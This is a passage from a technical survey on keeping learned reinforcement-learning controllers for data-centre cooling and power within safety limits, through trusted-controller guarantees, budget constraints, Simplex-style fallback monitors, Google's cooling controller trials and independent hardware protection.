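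Adjusting the parameters helps only a little. With b at 0.01, the excess at the end of the day is at most 0.96 °C, but the policy may depart by only 0.01 °C in the first step. An operator could instead assign a penalty of 100 to every degree above 32 °C, but this raises Γ to 100 and reduces the permitted distance in step 20 to 0.02 °C, even when the hall is at a harmless 25 °C. Counting violations does not work because the count jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

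A peak temperature or power limit therefore needs its own constraint, such as a model-based check on every action. The plant would carry out only actions that pass this check and lie within ACRL's permitted distance of the trusted controller's action. The controller's action is always within that distance, so an acceptable action exists whenever the controller's action would respect the peak limit. But the policy's earlier departures from the controller may have warmed the hall so much that even the controller can no longer keep the temperature below the limit.

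### Reward that more learning cannot recover

Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. Yang and colleagues divide it into a part caused by the guarantee and a part caused by incomplete learning. They prove that the loss from the guarantee is at most the expected sum, over all steps, of

L_Q × max(0, η − (λε + b + G) ÷ Γ).

Here η is the largest difference between the actions of the trusted controller and those of the best unrestricted policy. L_Q is the largest change in reward per unit of distance, and G is any extra budget from the observed costs.

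Suppose η is 3, L_Q and Γ are both 1, and λ and G are both 0. The bound on the loss is 2.9 per step when b is 0.1 and 2 when b is 1. It falls to zero when b is 3, because the policy can then reach the best action at every step. A larger λ also lowers the bound if every step has some minimum cost.

More data does not reduce this loss, because the best actions may lie outside the permitted distance. The loss is largest when the trusted controller behaves very differently from the ideal policy, which is also when learning could improve performance the most. The formula gives an upper bound, so the real loss can be smaller. Part of the loss arises because ACRL's projection blocks some actions that would have turned out to satisfy the guarantee.

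Under an additional assumption about the plant model, the total loss from incomplete learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so the average loss per run falls tenfold when the number of runs rises a hundredfold. This bound holds only with high probability, but the cost guarantee does not depend on it. A smaller λ or b speeds up learning because it leaves fewer policies to explore.

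### The carbon-aware computing experiment

Yang and colleagues tested ACRL on a simulated data centre that postpones flexible work, such as training models, until renewable electricity is plentiful. The policy decides how much energy to use for computing in each step. Its reward rises with revenue from completed work and falls with the square of any energy use beyond the renewable supply. The reward also falls with the square of the change in energy use since the last step, which discourages switching servers on and off.

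The cost measures service quality. If x is the amount of unfinished work, the cost is x² + x + 1, so it is never below 1. The trusted controller ignores carbon and revenue and runs as much work as it can. The simulation based supply on hourly records of Californian renewable generation and demand on hourly records of processor use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, both from 2019. Training used 4,000 runs based on the first three months, and testing used the last two months.

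The appendix gives the violation rates, meaning how often each method broke the anytime guarantee.

| Method | Violation rate, λ = 2 | Violation rate, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Shown only in a chart | Shown only in a chart |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (average limit) | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| Untrained policy with projection | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary learned policy with projection | 0% | 0% |
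| ACRL | 0% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues report that constrained reinforcement learning broke the anytime guarantee less often than ordinary reinforcement learning. The constrained method always met its own limit on the average cost, even when it broke the anytime guarantee in more than half of cases. It did worse at the looser setting, probably because its average limit used the same λ and so loosened too.

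Without protection, the learned policy had a worst test-run cost of 5,015.62 and an average of 2,070.14, compared with 34.95 and 27.92 for the trusted controller. It evidently let a huge backlog build up.

Projection alone was enough for safety, but it did not produce a good policy. The untrained policy with projection lost 61 to 64.51 units of reward relative to the best learned policy. At every setting, ACRL lost less reward than a policy trained without projection that had it added only afterwards. This is evidence that a policy should train under the same restrictions it will face in use.

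These settings are loose for a data hall. With λ at 2, the policy may incur three times the controller's cost, plus the allowance b, which was 2 per step in the cost comparison. If a run lasts 24 steps, the policy's limit on the controller's worst run is 3 × 34.95 + 24 × 2, or about 153. With λ at 6, the limit is about 293, more than eight times the controller's cost. An eightfold increase in delay may be acceptable for work that can wait, but few operators would accept that much more overheating.

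The zero violation rates confirm the proof in a simulation whose equations Yang and colleagues wrote. They do not show that an operator could determine the sensitivity of a real plant.

Another simulation in the appendix models a small data centre that runs AI models on renewable power stored in a battery. At each step the policy chooses how much energy to use. Larger models give better answers but use more energy. The cost is the square of the fossil energy used. With λ at 5 and b at 6, ACRL lost more reward than constrained reinforcement learning, and raising λ to 7 reduced the loss. Yang and colleagues give no violation rates for this test.

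### Learning-augmented algorithms

Learning-augmented algorithms also combine machine learning with a worst-case bound. Yang and colleagues describe three designs: switching between the learned policy and a trusted one, blending their actions with an adjustable weight, or projecting the learned action to within a certain distance of the trusted one. Switching raises the separate question of when to take control away from the learned policy.

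All of these designs require the plant's dynamics, the equations that link its state and action to its next state. With exact dynamics, an algorithm can simulate the trusted controller alongside the real plant and calculate J_h† directly, without sensitivity bounds. This may be realistic for scheduling, because the new backlog equals the old backlog plus new work minus finished work. If job durations are known, the scheduler can replay the trusted rule on the jobs that arrived. Air flow and heat in a hall are much harder to simulate.

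A controller can use forecasts instead of a learned policy. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) combines machine-learning predictions with conventional ones and keeps adjusting the weight on each. For example, if the learned forecast of demand is 100 MW, the conventional one is 80 MW and the weight on the learned forecast is 0.75, the controller would plan for 95 MW. That weight should fall after a series of bad learned forecasts.

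Li proves a bound on the competitive ratio, which compares the algorithm's total cost with that of the best plan made with perfect foresight. A ratio of 2 means the cost is never more than twice that minimum. The method has been tested only numerically, and in those tests it remained stable even when the prediction errors were chosen to cause as much harm as possible.

Ren and colleagues suggest learning-augmented optimisation for the ComputeAmp framework described earlier. It could use a forecast of hot weather to reserve battery charge, while keeping a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

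### Conservative reinforcement learning

Conservative reinforcement learning also compares a policy with a known baseline. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes the usual condition that, with high probability, the policy's cumulative expected performance never falls below the baseline's. This condition usually concerns the reward, so an operator who cares about temperature has to include temperature in the reward.

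Many versions allow a small shortfall, and any unused allowance accumulates as ACRL's budget does. Suppose the baseline earns 100 a day and the policy's total must be at least 95% of the baseline's. If the policy copies the baseline for 19 days, it earns 1,900, which is 95% of what the baseline earns in 20 days. The policy could then earn nothing on day 20 and still meet the requirement.

The condition also covers only expected performance, so an unlucky run can be far worse. Yang and colleagues cite Garcelon and others (2020), who point out that no algorithm can guarantee such a condition in every round with certainty. ACRL avoids this limitation by assuming known sensitivity bounds, which conservative methods generally do not require.

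A baseline is still useful when the cost limit is absolute rather than relative to the baseline. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that the learner starts with a safe policy and knows that policy's expected cost, because the learner has no other way to identify a safe action before it has data. The paper's method keeps the expected cost of each run within a budget throughout learning, though the actual cost of a run can exceed it.

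### Fixed budgets and their computational cost

An operator may prefer a fixed budget to a comparison with a controller. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) study policies whose total cost must stay within a budget B at every step of every run. They allow negative costs, so the model suits a battery, where discharging adds to the total, recharging subtracts from it, and B is the usable capacity.

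A policy for this problem has to depend on how much of the budget it has used. For example, a site that has drained 24 MWh from a 25 MWh battery should act differently than if it had drained only 5 MWh, even with the same weather and workload. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that ignores past use can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They add the cumulative cost to the state, remove every action that could immediately exceed the budget, and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

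They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. It is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. For example, if a site on battery power can run or skip each of 40 jobs that differ in value and energy use, there are about 1.1 trillion possible selections (2⁴⁰). With two or more budgets, such as energy and water, even finding a policy that stays within them is NP-hard, however little reward it earns.

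This result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. If the site measures battery energy in steps of 0.1 MWh, a 25 MWh battery has only 251 levels, and a planner can work through them job by job. A second budget with 251 levels gives about 63,000 combinations, so the work grows quickly with each additional budget.

When costs are measured more finely, McMahan and Zhu round them down to a coarser grid, so the policy may exceed the budget slightly. To stay within 25 MWh despite an error of up to 1 MWh, the site can plan for 24 MWh. This may lose a lot of reward, for example if the most valuable job needs exactly 25 MWh. In their experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a version that allowed a 10% excess handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

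*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later presented an approximation scheme for this and related constraints. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends budget tracking to offline learning. The state includes the remaining budget, and the policy may choose only actions whose estimated future cost fits within it. When outcomes are random, this limits only the expected cost, so an individual run can still exceed the budget.

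McMahan and Zhu leave open how a policy could stay within its budget while it learns. ACRL does this for its own kind of limit because it has a trusted controller to imitate and a known bound on how much harm departing from that controller can do, neither of which a fixed budget provides.

### Guarantees with similar names

Papers also use "anytime" and "hard" for much weaker guarantees. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "anytime" refers to the stages of training, not the steps of a run. Every intermediate policy must keep its expected cost within a limit, with a chosen level of confidence.

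*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lets the constraints change unpredictably from run to run, but permits violations. The bound on total violations grows with the square root of the number of runs, so it is roughly ten times as high after 10,000 runs as after 100. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) calls its constraints hard, but a policy satisfies them if its expected cost per run is within the limit, so individual runs can still exceed it. An operator comparing such methods should check whether each constraint applies only to an expected value.

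### When a sensitivity bound is wrong

ACRL's guarantee holds if the operator overestimates the sensitivity, but the permitted distance shrinks and the policy earns less. If the operator underestimates it, the guarantee no longer holds. In the worked case, if the true sensitivity were 3 instead of 1, the permitted departure of 2.0 in step 20 could add 6.0 to the cost, three times the total allowance.

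The error can also compound, because ACRL uses the same sensitivity to infer the trusted controller's cost. Suppose λ is 1, b is 0.1, and the controller would incur a cost of 1 in every step. The policy copies it in step 1, so its budget for step 2 is 1.1. It then departs by 1.0. The operator believes this adds at most 1 to the cost, but it adds 5, bringing the cost of that step to 6. ACRL calculates that the controller's cost must have been at least 5 and raises the budget to 5.1. The policy may now depart almost five times as far, even though it has already accumulated a cost of 7, well above its limit of 4.2.

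Sensitivity is hard to bound in a data hall because it varies with operating conditions. Under the heat balance used earlier, when 1,000 kW of heat warms 100 kg/s of air, losing 1 kg/s of airflow raises the temperature by about 0.1 °C. At 50 kg/s the same loss raises it by about 0.4 °C, or 0.8 °C if the heat also doubles. A valid bound has to cover the lowest airflow and the highest load, so on an ordinary day the policy would get about an eighth of the freedom that would be safe. Operating records are of limited help because they show only the steepest response so far.

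The cost in the carbon-aware experiment has the same property. The slope of x² + x + 1 is 3 when x is 1 and 21 when x is 10, so bounding the slope requires a maximum backlog.

The rate at which disturbances fade can also change. Once a chiller is at its maximum output, the trusted controller may be unable to remove any extra heat. If differences never faded in the earlier example, where Γ was about 3, Γ would rise to 96 at the start of a day of 96 periods. The permitted distance would then have to be about 32 times smaller on the days when the site is closest to an emergency.

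### When the trusted controller is the problem

The guarantee compares the policy with the trusted controller, so it provides no protection when the controller would fail. If a chiller breaks down and the controller lets the hall reach 45 °C, which is 13 °C above the limit, the controller incurs a cost of 13 per period. With λ at 1, the guarantee allows the policy to incur 26 per period.

Projection can also block an action that is better than the controller's. Suppose the controller keeps the fans slow because one temperature sensor is stuck at 25 °C, while the policy also uses the server temperatures and proposes full cooling. ACRL would pull the policy's action back towards the controller's, because it limits the distance between the two actions whether the policy adds cooling or reduces it. An operator could exempt actions that add cooling, but these use more power and would need a separate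 check against the site's electrical limit.

Many conventional controllers may not meet ACRL's requirements. The proof assumes that a small change in state causes only a small change in the controller's action. A rule that starts a second chiller at 28 °C violates this assumption, because the action jumps when the temperature rises from 27.9 to 28.1 °C. A PID loop adds up past errors, so the state has to include that sum. Operators also help keep the existing system safe by overriding the controller in unusual conditions, but ACRL's calculation cannot include their decisions.

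### Weaker assumptions in later work

Yang and colleagues call for methods with milder assumptions, but argue that no method can guarantee limits of this kind without some knowledge of the system. Later work mostly supports this. Methods that require less knowledge tend to give weaker guarantees or replace one assumption with another.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts with many possible models of the plant's dynamics and narrows them down with data from operation. It explores only where a known safe policy could take over afterwards, whichever model is correct. It does not need to compare every action with a trusted one, but the proof still uses a Lipschitz constant L to limit how errors grow. If model error and noise add up to 0.1 per step, the possible deviation after ten steps is about 0.45 when L is 0.8 and about 2.6 when L is 1.2. Planning far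 ahead therefore requires an accurate model or a plant that damps its own disturbances.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a policy against a limited number of sampled versions of the dynamics. It proves that, with high probability, the final policy performs close to the best safe one, so an operator would have to decide what chance of failure is acceptable.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies a learner that starts controlling a linear system without knowing its exact parameters. The learner must stay safe with a probability that approaches 1 as the run gets longer, while the baseline controller, which knows the parameters, must be safe with certainty. A data hall is roughly linear only near its usual operating point, so the result applies least to the large departures from that point that matter in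 an emergency.

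## Handing control back to a conventional controller

ACRL keeps a policy close to a trusted controller at all times. Fallback instead lets the policy act freely until a monitor transfers control to the conventional controller. The conventional controller can be inefficient, but it must be able to bring the plant back within its limits from whatever state the policy has left it in, so the monitor must transfer control while recovery is still possible.

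### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade control software while it runs. Engineers have since applied it to deep learning and reinforcement learning. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, here the learned policy
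- a simple safe controller, here the site's conventional controller
- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the plant.

Slides from Purdue University describe a similar pairing in the Boeing 777. Its flight-control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's.

The monitor only has to check that the safe controller could still take over after the policy's action, not whether the action is a good one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. An admissible state meets every limit now. In a recoverable state, the safe controller can also keep the plant within its limits from then on. If the limit is 32 °C, a hall at 31.9 °C is admissible, but it is not recoverable if it is still warming and extra cooling takes three minutes to arrive.

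The original design requires proof that the safe controller is safe, and few operators could prove this for a mixture of PID loops and rules. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related approach in which the system can always return to the last safe plan it computed. In a data hall, this could work as follows:

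1. At 10:00, the monitor simulates the policy's next action followed by full cooling. The hall stays below 32 °C, so the monitor stores the full-cooling plan and permits the action.
2. At 10:05, it simulates the next proposal in the same way, and the hall exceeds 32 °C.
3. The monitor rejects that proposal and carries out the plan it stored at 10:00.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that their version is safe and demonstrate it on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, whose controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. In a data hall, this approach would rely on a thermal model accurate enough for the simulations, instead of relying on the old controller to be safe.

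### Calculating the switching temperature

A simpler monitor switches to the fallback at a fixed temperature, which depends on how far the hall could warm before the fallback takes effect. Suppose the air entering the servers must stay at or below 32 °C. If the cooling fails, this air warms by 0.6 °C a minute, as in the hall described earlier. The monitor checks the temperature every 5 minutes, and the fallback takes 3 minutes to work.

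The fallback's delay alone allows 3 × 0.6, or 1.8 °C, of warming. The hall is therefore recoverable only up to 30.2 °C. The monitor may also miss the start of the problem. If the cooling fails just after a check, the hall warms for 5 minutes before the next one, which adds 3 °C. The switching temperature is therefore

limit − fastest warming rate × (time between checks + time for fallback to take effect) = 32 − 0.6 × (5 + 3) = 27.2 °C.

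*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same method in general terms, as shrinking the set of recoverable states by the most the plant's state can change in one time step.

| Conditions | Switching temperature |
|---|---|
| As above | 27.2 °C |
| A check every minute | 29.6 °C |
| A check every 15 minutes | 21.2 °C |
| A spare chiller that needs 10 minutes to start | 23.0 °C |
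| A sensor that may read 1 °C too low | 26.2 °C |

If a policy has a 15-minute control period, its monitor should run more often than that. A monitor that triggers at 21.2 °C would take control from the policy well below the usual setpoint of 25 to 26 °C.

The calculation assumes that the warming stops as soon as the fallback takes effect. If the warming instead slows steadily to zero over another four minutes, the hall warms by a further 1.2 °C, so the switch has to happen at 26.0 °C.

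Some halls have no workable switching temperature. If a hall stores heat only in its air and warms by 12 °C a minute, it gains 36 °C during the fallback's three-minute delay, however often the monitor checks the temperature. That hall needs cooling that continues through the failure, such as battery-powered fans and a tank of chilled water.

### Switching before the hall is unsafe

In the example, switching to the conventional controller at 27.2 °C leaves a margin of 4.8 °C below 32 °C to allow for the delay before that controller has any effect. If the monitor waited for 32 °C, the hall could reach 36.8 °C during the delay. Critics' objection that fallback reacts only after the plant has become unsafe is true of a monitor that waits this long.

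A predictive monitor can also act early, by comparing the temperature it predicts for the next check with the highest recoverable temperature, here 30.2 °C. Suppose the hall is at 26 °C and a large job is about to warm it by 1 °C a minute. The monitor predicts 31 °C at the next check, so it switches at once, although a fixed threshold of 27.2 °C would leave the policy in control. If the hall is at 28.5 °C and the prediction is 29 °C, the policy can keep control.

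Reachability analysis calculates every state that a system could reach within a given time, instead of relying on a single prediction that may be wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to autonomous vehicles and identifies the switching logic as the main difficulty in designing a Simplex system. For a data hall, the calculation would have to include possible equipment failures. A prediction that assumes the chiller will keep running gives no protection if the chiller stops a minute later, whereas the 27.2 °C threshold covers a complete loss of cooling.

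Switching to the conventional controller early reduces the energy saved. If a policy saves 10% of cooling energy and the monitor takes control away for a fifth of the time, the saving falls to about 8%. The policy also has to keep the hall below the switching temperature. At 27 °C the hall is only 0.2 °C below it, so in practice the policy would have to keep the hall cooler.

### Google's 2018 cooling controller

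The best-known example of fallback in a data centre is a system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2018. Google had announced two years earlier that machine learning had cut its cooling energy by up to 40%. That earlier software only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand, and the operators told the developers that this took too much effort and supervision.

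*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how the 2018 system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. The software then chose the combination that met its safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use, and sent it to the data centre.

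Google listed eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints
- automatic transfer to a neutral state if a breach occurs
- smooth transfers, to prevent sudden changes in the plant
- two-layer verification, in which the cloud software checks each action against the operators' constraints and the local control system checks it again
- constant communication between the cloud software and the plant
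- uncertainty estimates, which eliminate actions that the software has little confidence in
- the site's existing rules as a backup
- human override at any time.

The automatic transfer in this list happens after a breach, so the system relied on the earlier checks to prevent one. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao describe the design of these safeguards, but they don't give the switching thresholds or the number of breaches or transfers.

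The reported improvement in power used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, compared with the site's performance before the software took control. At a site where cooling takes 7% of the electricity, 30% of that is about 2% of the total. A comparison with past performance cannot fully separate the controller's effect from changes in weather, equipment or maintenance.

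The earlier 40% figure has drawn similar criticism. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites the figure nearly a decade later, and warns that such figures may be of little use to operators estimating their own savings.

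### What Google published later, and whether the system was reinforcement learning

Four years later, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at Google and DeepMind gave a much more technical account of a related controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They call its core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. The buildings in the study were harder to control because cooling demand changed more often and the policy had to coordinate several chillers. The paper gives no new savings or safety figures for Google's own sites.

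Whether the 2018 system counts as reinforcement learning is disputed. Electronics Cooling (2018), a trade publication, described it as reinforcement learning. Months before the direct controller was announced, Irpan (2018), who worked at Google Brain, had listed Google's data-centre project as one of only two production uses of deep reinforcement learning he could find. But Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public primary sources are also consistent with predictive control.

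The disagreement is partly about definitions. Lazic and colleagues call their model-predictive controller an application of reinforcement learning. Google's system probably qualifies too under that broad usage, and the similarity that Luo and colleagues report is the best evidence that the system did more than predict. The label hardly matters for fallback, because a monitor can take control away from either kind of controller.

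### Field trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their controller at two sites with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One was a chiller plant that cooled several university buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The conventional controller at each site was a set of rules that Trane had tuned before the trials.

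Every five minutes, the policy chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. It had to obey 59 constraints on actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The software could guarantee that the action constraints were met by generating only permitted actions, for example chilled-water setpoints between 4.4 and 11.1 °C.

It could only predict the second group. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predicted the highest or lowest value of each reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit, an action passed only if

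average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. If the networks predict 7.0 °C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the average plus one standard deviation is 7.3 °C, so the software rejects the action. An action with an average of 7.1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.05 °C passes because the networks agree more closely, which brings the sum to 7.15 °C.

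This margin is fairly small. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, an action exactly at the boundary would still have a 16% chance of breaking the limit. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction because they learn from the same data. Luo and colleagues therefore claim that the sensor limits hold only if the prediction model is correct.

The software evaluated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step and usually chose the one with the best energy prediction after a penalty for uncertainty. It explored in 5% of steps, favouring promising actions with less certain predictions. These actions also had to pass the checks on predicted readings.

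The conventional rules ran the plant by default, and the policy took over only when an operator switched it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the policy broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Trane and the developers could also switch the policy off by hand, after which someone at Trane had to switch it back on.

Running out of permitted actions was a problem in practice. Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another, and the developers had to work out with Trane which ones the plant needed. In other cases, the conventional rules took actions that the policy's constraints prohibited. The system can therefore hand back control because the constraints are wrong, not just because the policy is dangerous.

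Each trial lasted three months, with the policy and the conventional rules controlling the plant on alternate days. The comparison matched hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy saved about 9% of the plant's energy at one site and 13% at the other. According to the survey, the 9% was at the university and the 13% at the mixed-use building. The policy met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did.

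This is stronger evidence of savings than a comparison with past performance, but it is weaker evidence about fallback because the analysis excluded the two hours after each change of control, when a transfer is most likely to cause problems. The exclusion was meant to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. The buildings could also tolerate small violations, and a data hall may have less room for them.

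The savings were smaller in warm weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and the policy had fewer choices. If the same holds in data centres, an operator could return control to the conventional rules on the hottest afternoons and lose relatively little of the energy saving.

### Faults that affect both controllers

A second controller does not help if it relies on the same faulty information as the first. Suppose the policy, the monitor and the conventional controller share a temperature sensor that reads 3 °C too low. The monitor switches to the conventional controller when the sensor shows 27.2 °C, but the air is already at 30.2 °C and could reach 35 °C before the switch takes effect. The conventional controller also underestimates how much cooling the hall needs.

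NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) likewise notes that comparing the outputs of duplicate controllers can reveal a fault in one of them but misses a common-mode fault, which affects both in the same way. The monitor therefore needs some sensors of its own, preferably of a different type or in a different place. It could also compare the air temperature with the temperatures that the servers report.

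Faulty readings were common in the building trials. Luo and colleagues found missing data, sensors stuck at one value, sudden jumps and implausible readings. Their software detected many of these problems automatically, but they discovered others only by watching the policy's performance closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant.

Correcting a sensor can also cause a policy to exceed a temperature limit. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. The policy learned to request 8.3 °C from the chiller to get 7.2 °C water in the pipe. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would have raised the water in the pipe to about 8.3 °C until the policy adapted.

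A lost connection is dangerous when the policy runs in the cloud. If the plant keeps the last settings it received, airflow chosen for a quiet night may still be in use when the morning's work begins. The monitor and the conventional controller therefore have to run at the site, and a local timer should start the fallback when new instructions stop arriving. The timer must be short, because if it allows two missed five-minute messages and nothing else monitors the temperature, the hall can warm for 10 minutes before the transfer starts.

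### Abrupt transfers and repeated switching

The transfer can disturb the plant because a PID controller may keep adding up errors while the policy is in control. Suppose the PID controller's target is 25 °C, the policy holds the hall at 24 °C for an hour, and each degree-minute of error changes the controller's cooling-valve command by one percentage point. By the end of the hour, that command has shifted 60 percentage points towards closing the valve, so if the controller takes over during an emergency, it starts by reducing the cooling.

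Engineers use bumpless transfer to prevent a sudden jump in valve position when the PID controller takes over. While the controller is inactive, the software keeps resetting its accumulated error so that its output matches the present valve position.

Making the transfer too smooth also causes problems, because the fallback must take over at a lower temperature. In the earlier example, taking eight minutes instead of three to reach full cooling lowers the switching temperature from 27.2 to 24.2 °C. A sensible compromise is to increase cooling quickly but reduce it slowly. Even then, the site may have to start large motors one after another to avoid overloading its electrical supply.

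Control can also pass back and forth repeatedly between the policy and the conventional controller. If the monitor switches to the conventional controller at 27.2 °C and returns control at 27.1 °C, the policy can warm the hall again and trigger another transfer within minutes. A lower return temperature, such as 25 °C, and a minimum time under the conventional controller prevent this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control only once the system is safe and stable.

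Waiting before returning control to the learned policy does not correct it, and it may repeat its mistake when the same conditions return. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) notes that earlier work offered no established guidelines for returning control and no way to correct a learned controller after a failure. Its method retrains the controller, heavily penalising the actions that made the monitor intervene. Requiring a person to restore control, as in the building trials after a manual switch-off, is slower but gives engineers a chance to find the cause.

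### When the conventional controller cannot recover

A policy can leave equipment in a state that the old controller would never have created. In the building trials, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, because frequent cycling wears them out. If a policy switches off a chiller just before the load rises, a fallback controller that obeys this limit may have to wait nearly two hours to restart it. Even at the slow rate of 0.06 °C a minute described earlier, the temperature would rise by about 7 °C in that time.

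Luo and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using separate rules to set the number of chillers, since their model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Other sites could let an emergency override the cycling rule. The monitor also has to track battery charge and the backlog of postponed jobs, as well as temperature. A drained battery limits what the fallback can do during a power emergency, and the backlog may already be too large for any scheduler to finish on time.

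Handing control back can also cause problems when equipment breaks, because the conventional controller was designed for a working plant. If a chiller fails, the monitor may register the rising temperature as a policy failure and switch control to rules that depend on that chiller.

The site may also lack the power to run its fallback. Suppose a site with a 100 MW limit has a PUE of 1.10 under the learned policy and 1.15 under the conventional controller. The operator uses the saving to install more servers, which raises IT power to 90 MW. Total demand is then 99 MW under the policy but 103.5 MW under the conventional controller, so switching to the fallback would exceed the limit. To keep the fallback usable without cutting work, the operator has to limit IT power to about 87 MW, which gives up some of the benefit of the policy.

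Handing back control is harder during a grid emergency. If the grid operator has told the site to stay below a power limit, a conventional controller that considers only temperature may increase cooling and exceed that limit. The controller therefore needs the current power limit and a rule for reducing IT load when it cannot meet both the power and temperature limits.

### Operators and manual override

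An operator may notice problems that no monitor was designed to detect, such as smoke, a leak or a technician working on a pump. Manual override should therefore take precedence over the policy, as it did in Google's system.

People are too slow to be the only safeguard. If an operator needs ten minutes to notice an alarm, understand it and act, the hall in the example warms by 6 °C. Automatic fallback has to handle fast failures, while manual override suits slower failures where the readings are ambiguous or the automatic response is making things worse.

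Operators also lose practice when a policy runs the plant for months. They may forget the conventional settings, or nobody may have updated them since new servers arrived. Regular use of the fallback can reveal these problems before an emergency. If the policy saves 10% of cooling energy, running the conventional controller for one day a month reduces that saving by about 0.3 percentage points. Some of those days should be hot and busy, because a successful test on a mild Sunday provides little evidence of the fallback's spare capacity.

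### Protection independent of both controllers

The last line of defence has to work when the policy, the monitor and the conventional controller all fail. These three may share a network, computer or power supply, and conventional software also has bugs, as AWS found in Tokyo. Protective devices therefore need their own sensors and a direct connection to the equipment they protect.

They also have to act much faster than a supervisory controller can. Suppose a site's limit is 100 MW and its load can jump by 30 MW within a second. A monitor that checks once a minute would have to keep the normal load below 70 MW to be sure of staying within the limit. Hardware that responds within a fraction of a second lets the site use more of its capacity.

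| Protection | What triggers it | What it does | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed power cap | High power in a processor or server | Slows the equipment | Slower answers and late jobs |
| Circuit breaker | Excess current | Disconnects the circuit | Racks without a working second feed lose power |
| Thermal shutdown | High temperature inside a server | Switches the server off | Running work stops, and unsaved work may be lost |

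Neither controller should be able to raise these limits. A policy may choose a lower power cap to save money, as in the scheduling methods described earlier, but a separate fixed cap must stay in force above it. Otherwise, a software error that raises the policy's cap also removes the protection against that error. If technicians disable a thermal shutdown to stop false alarms, the site should not let a learned policy control the cooling until they restore the shutdown.

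Operators should set protective devices, such as breakers and thermal shutdowns, to act only after the fallback controller has had time to work, because they interrupt or degrade the service. A breaker may prevent a fire but disconnect hundreds of servers. After a thermal shutdown, the site has to cool the hall and restart the machines in stages, which can take much longer than the original fault.

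A trial of a learned policy should report every fallback, emergency power cap, breaker trip and thermal shutdown alongside its temperature violations. If overheated servers switched themselves off before the room air reached the 32 °C limit, the trial would record no temperature violation despite the outage.
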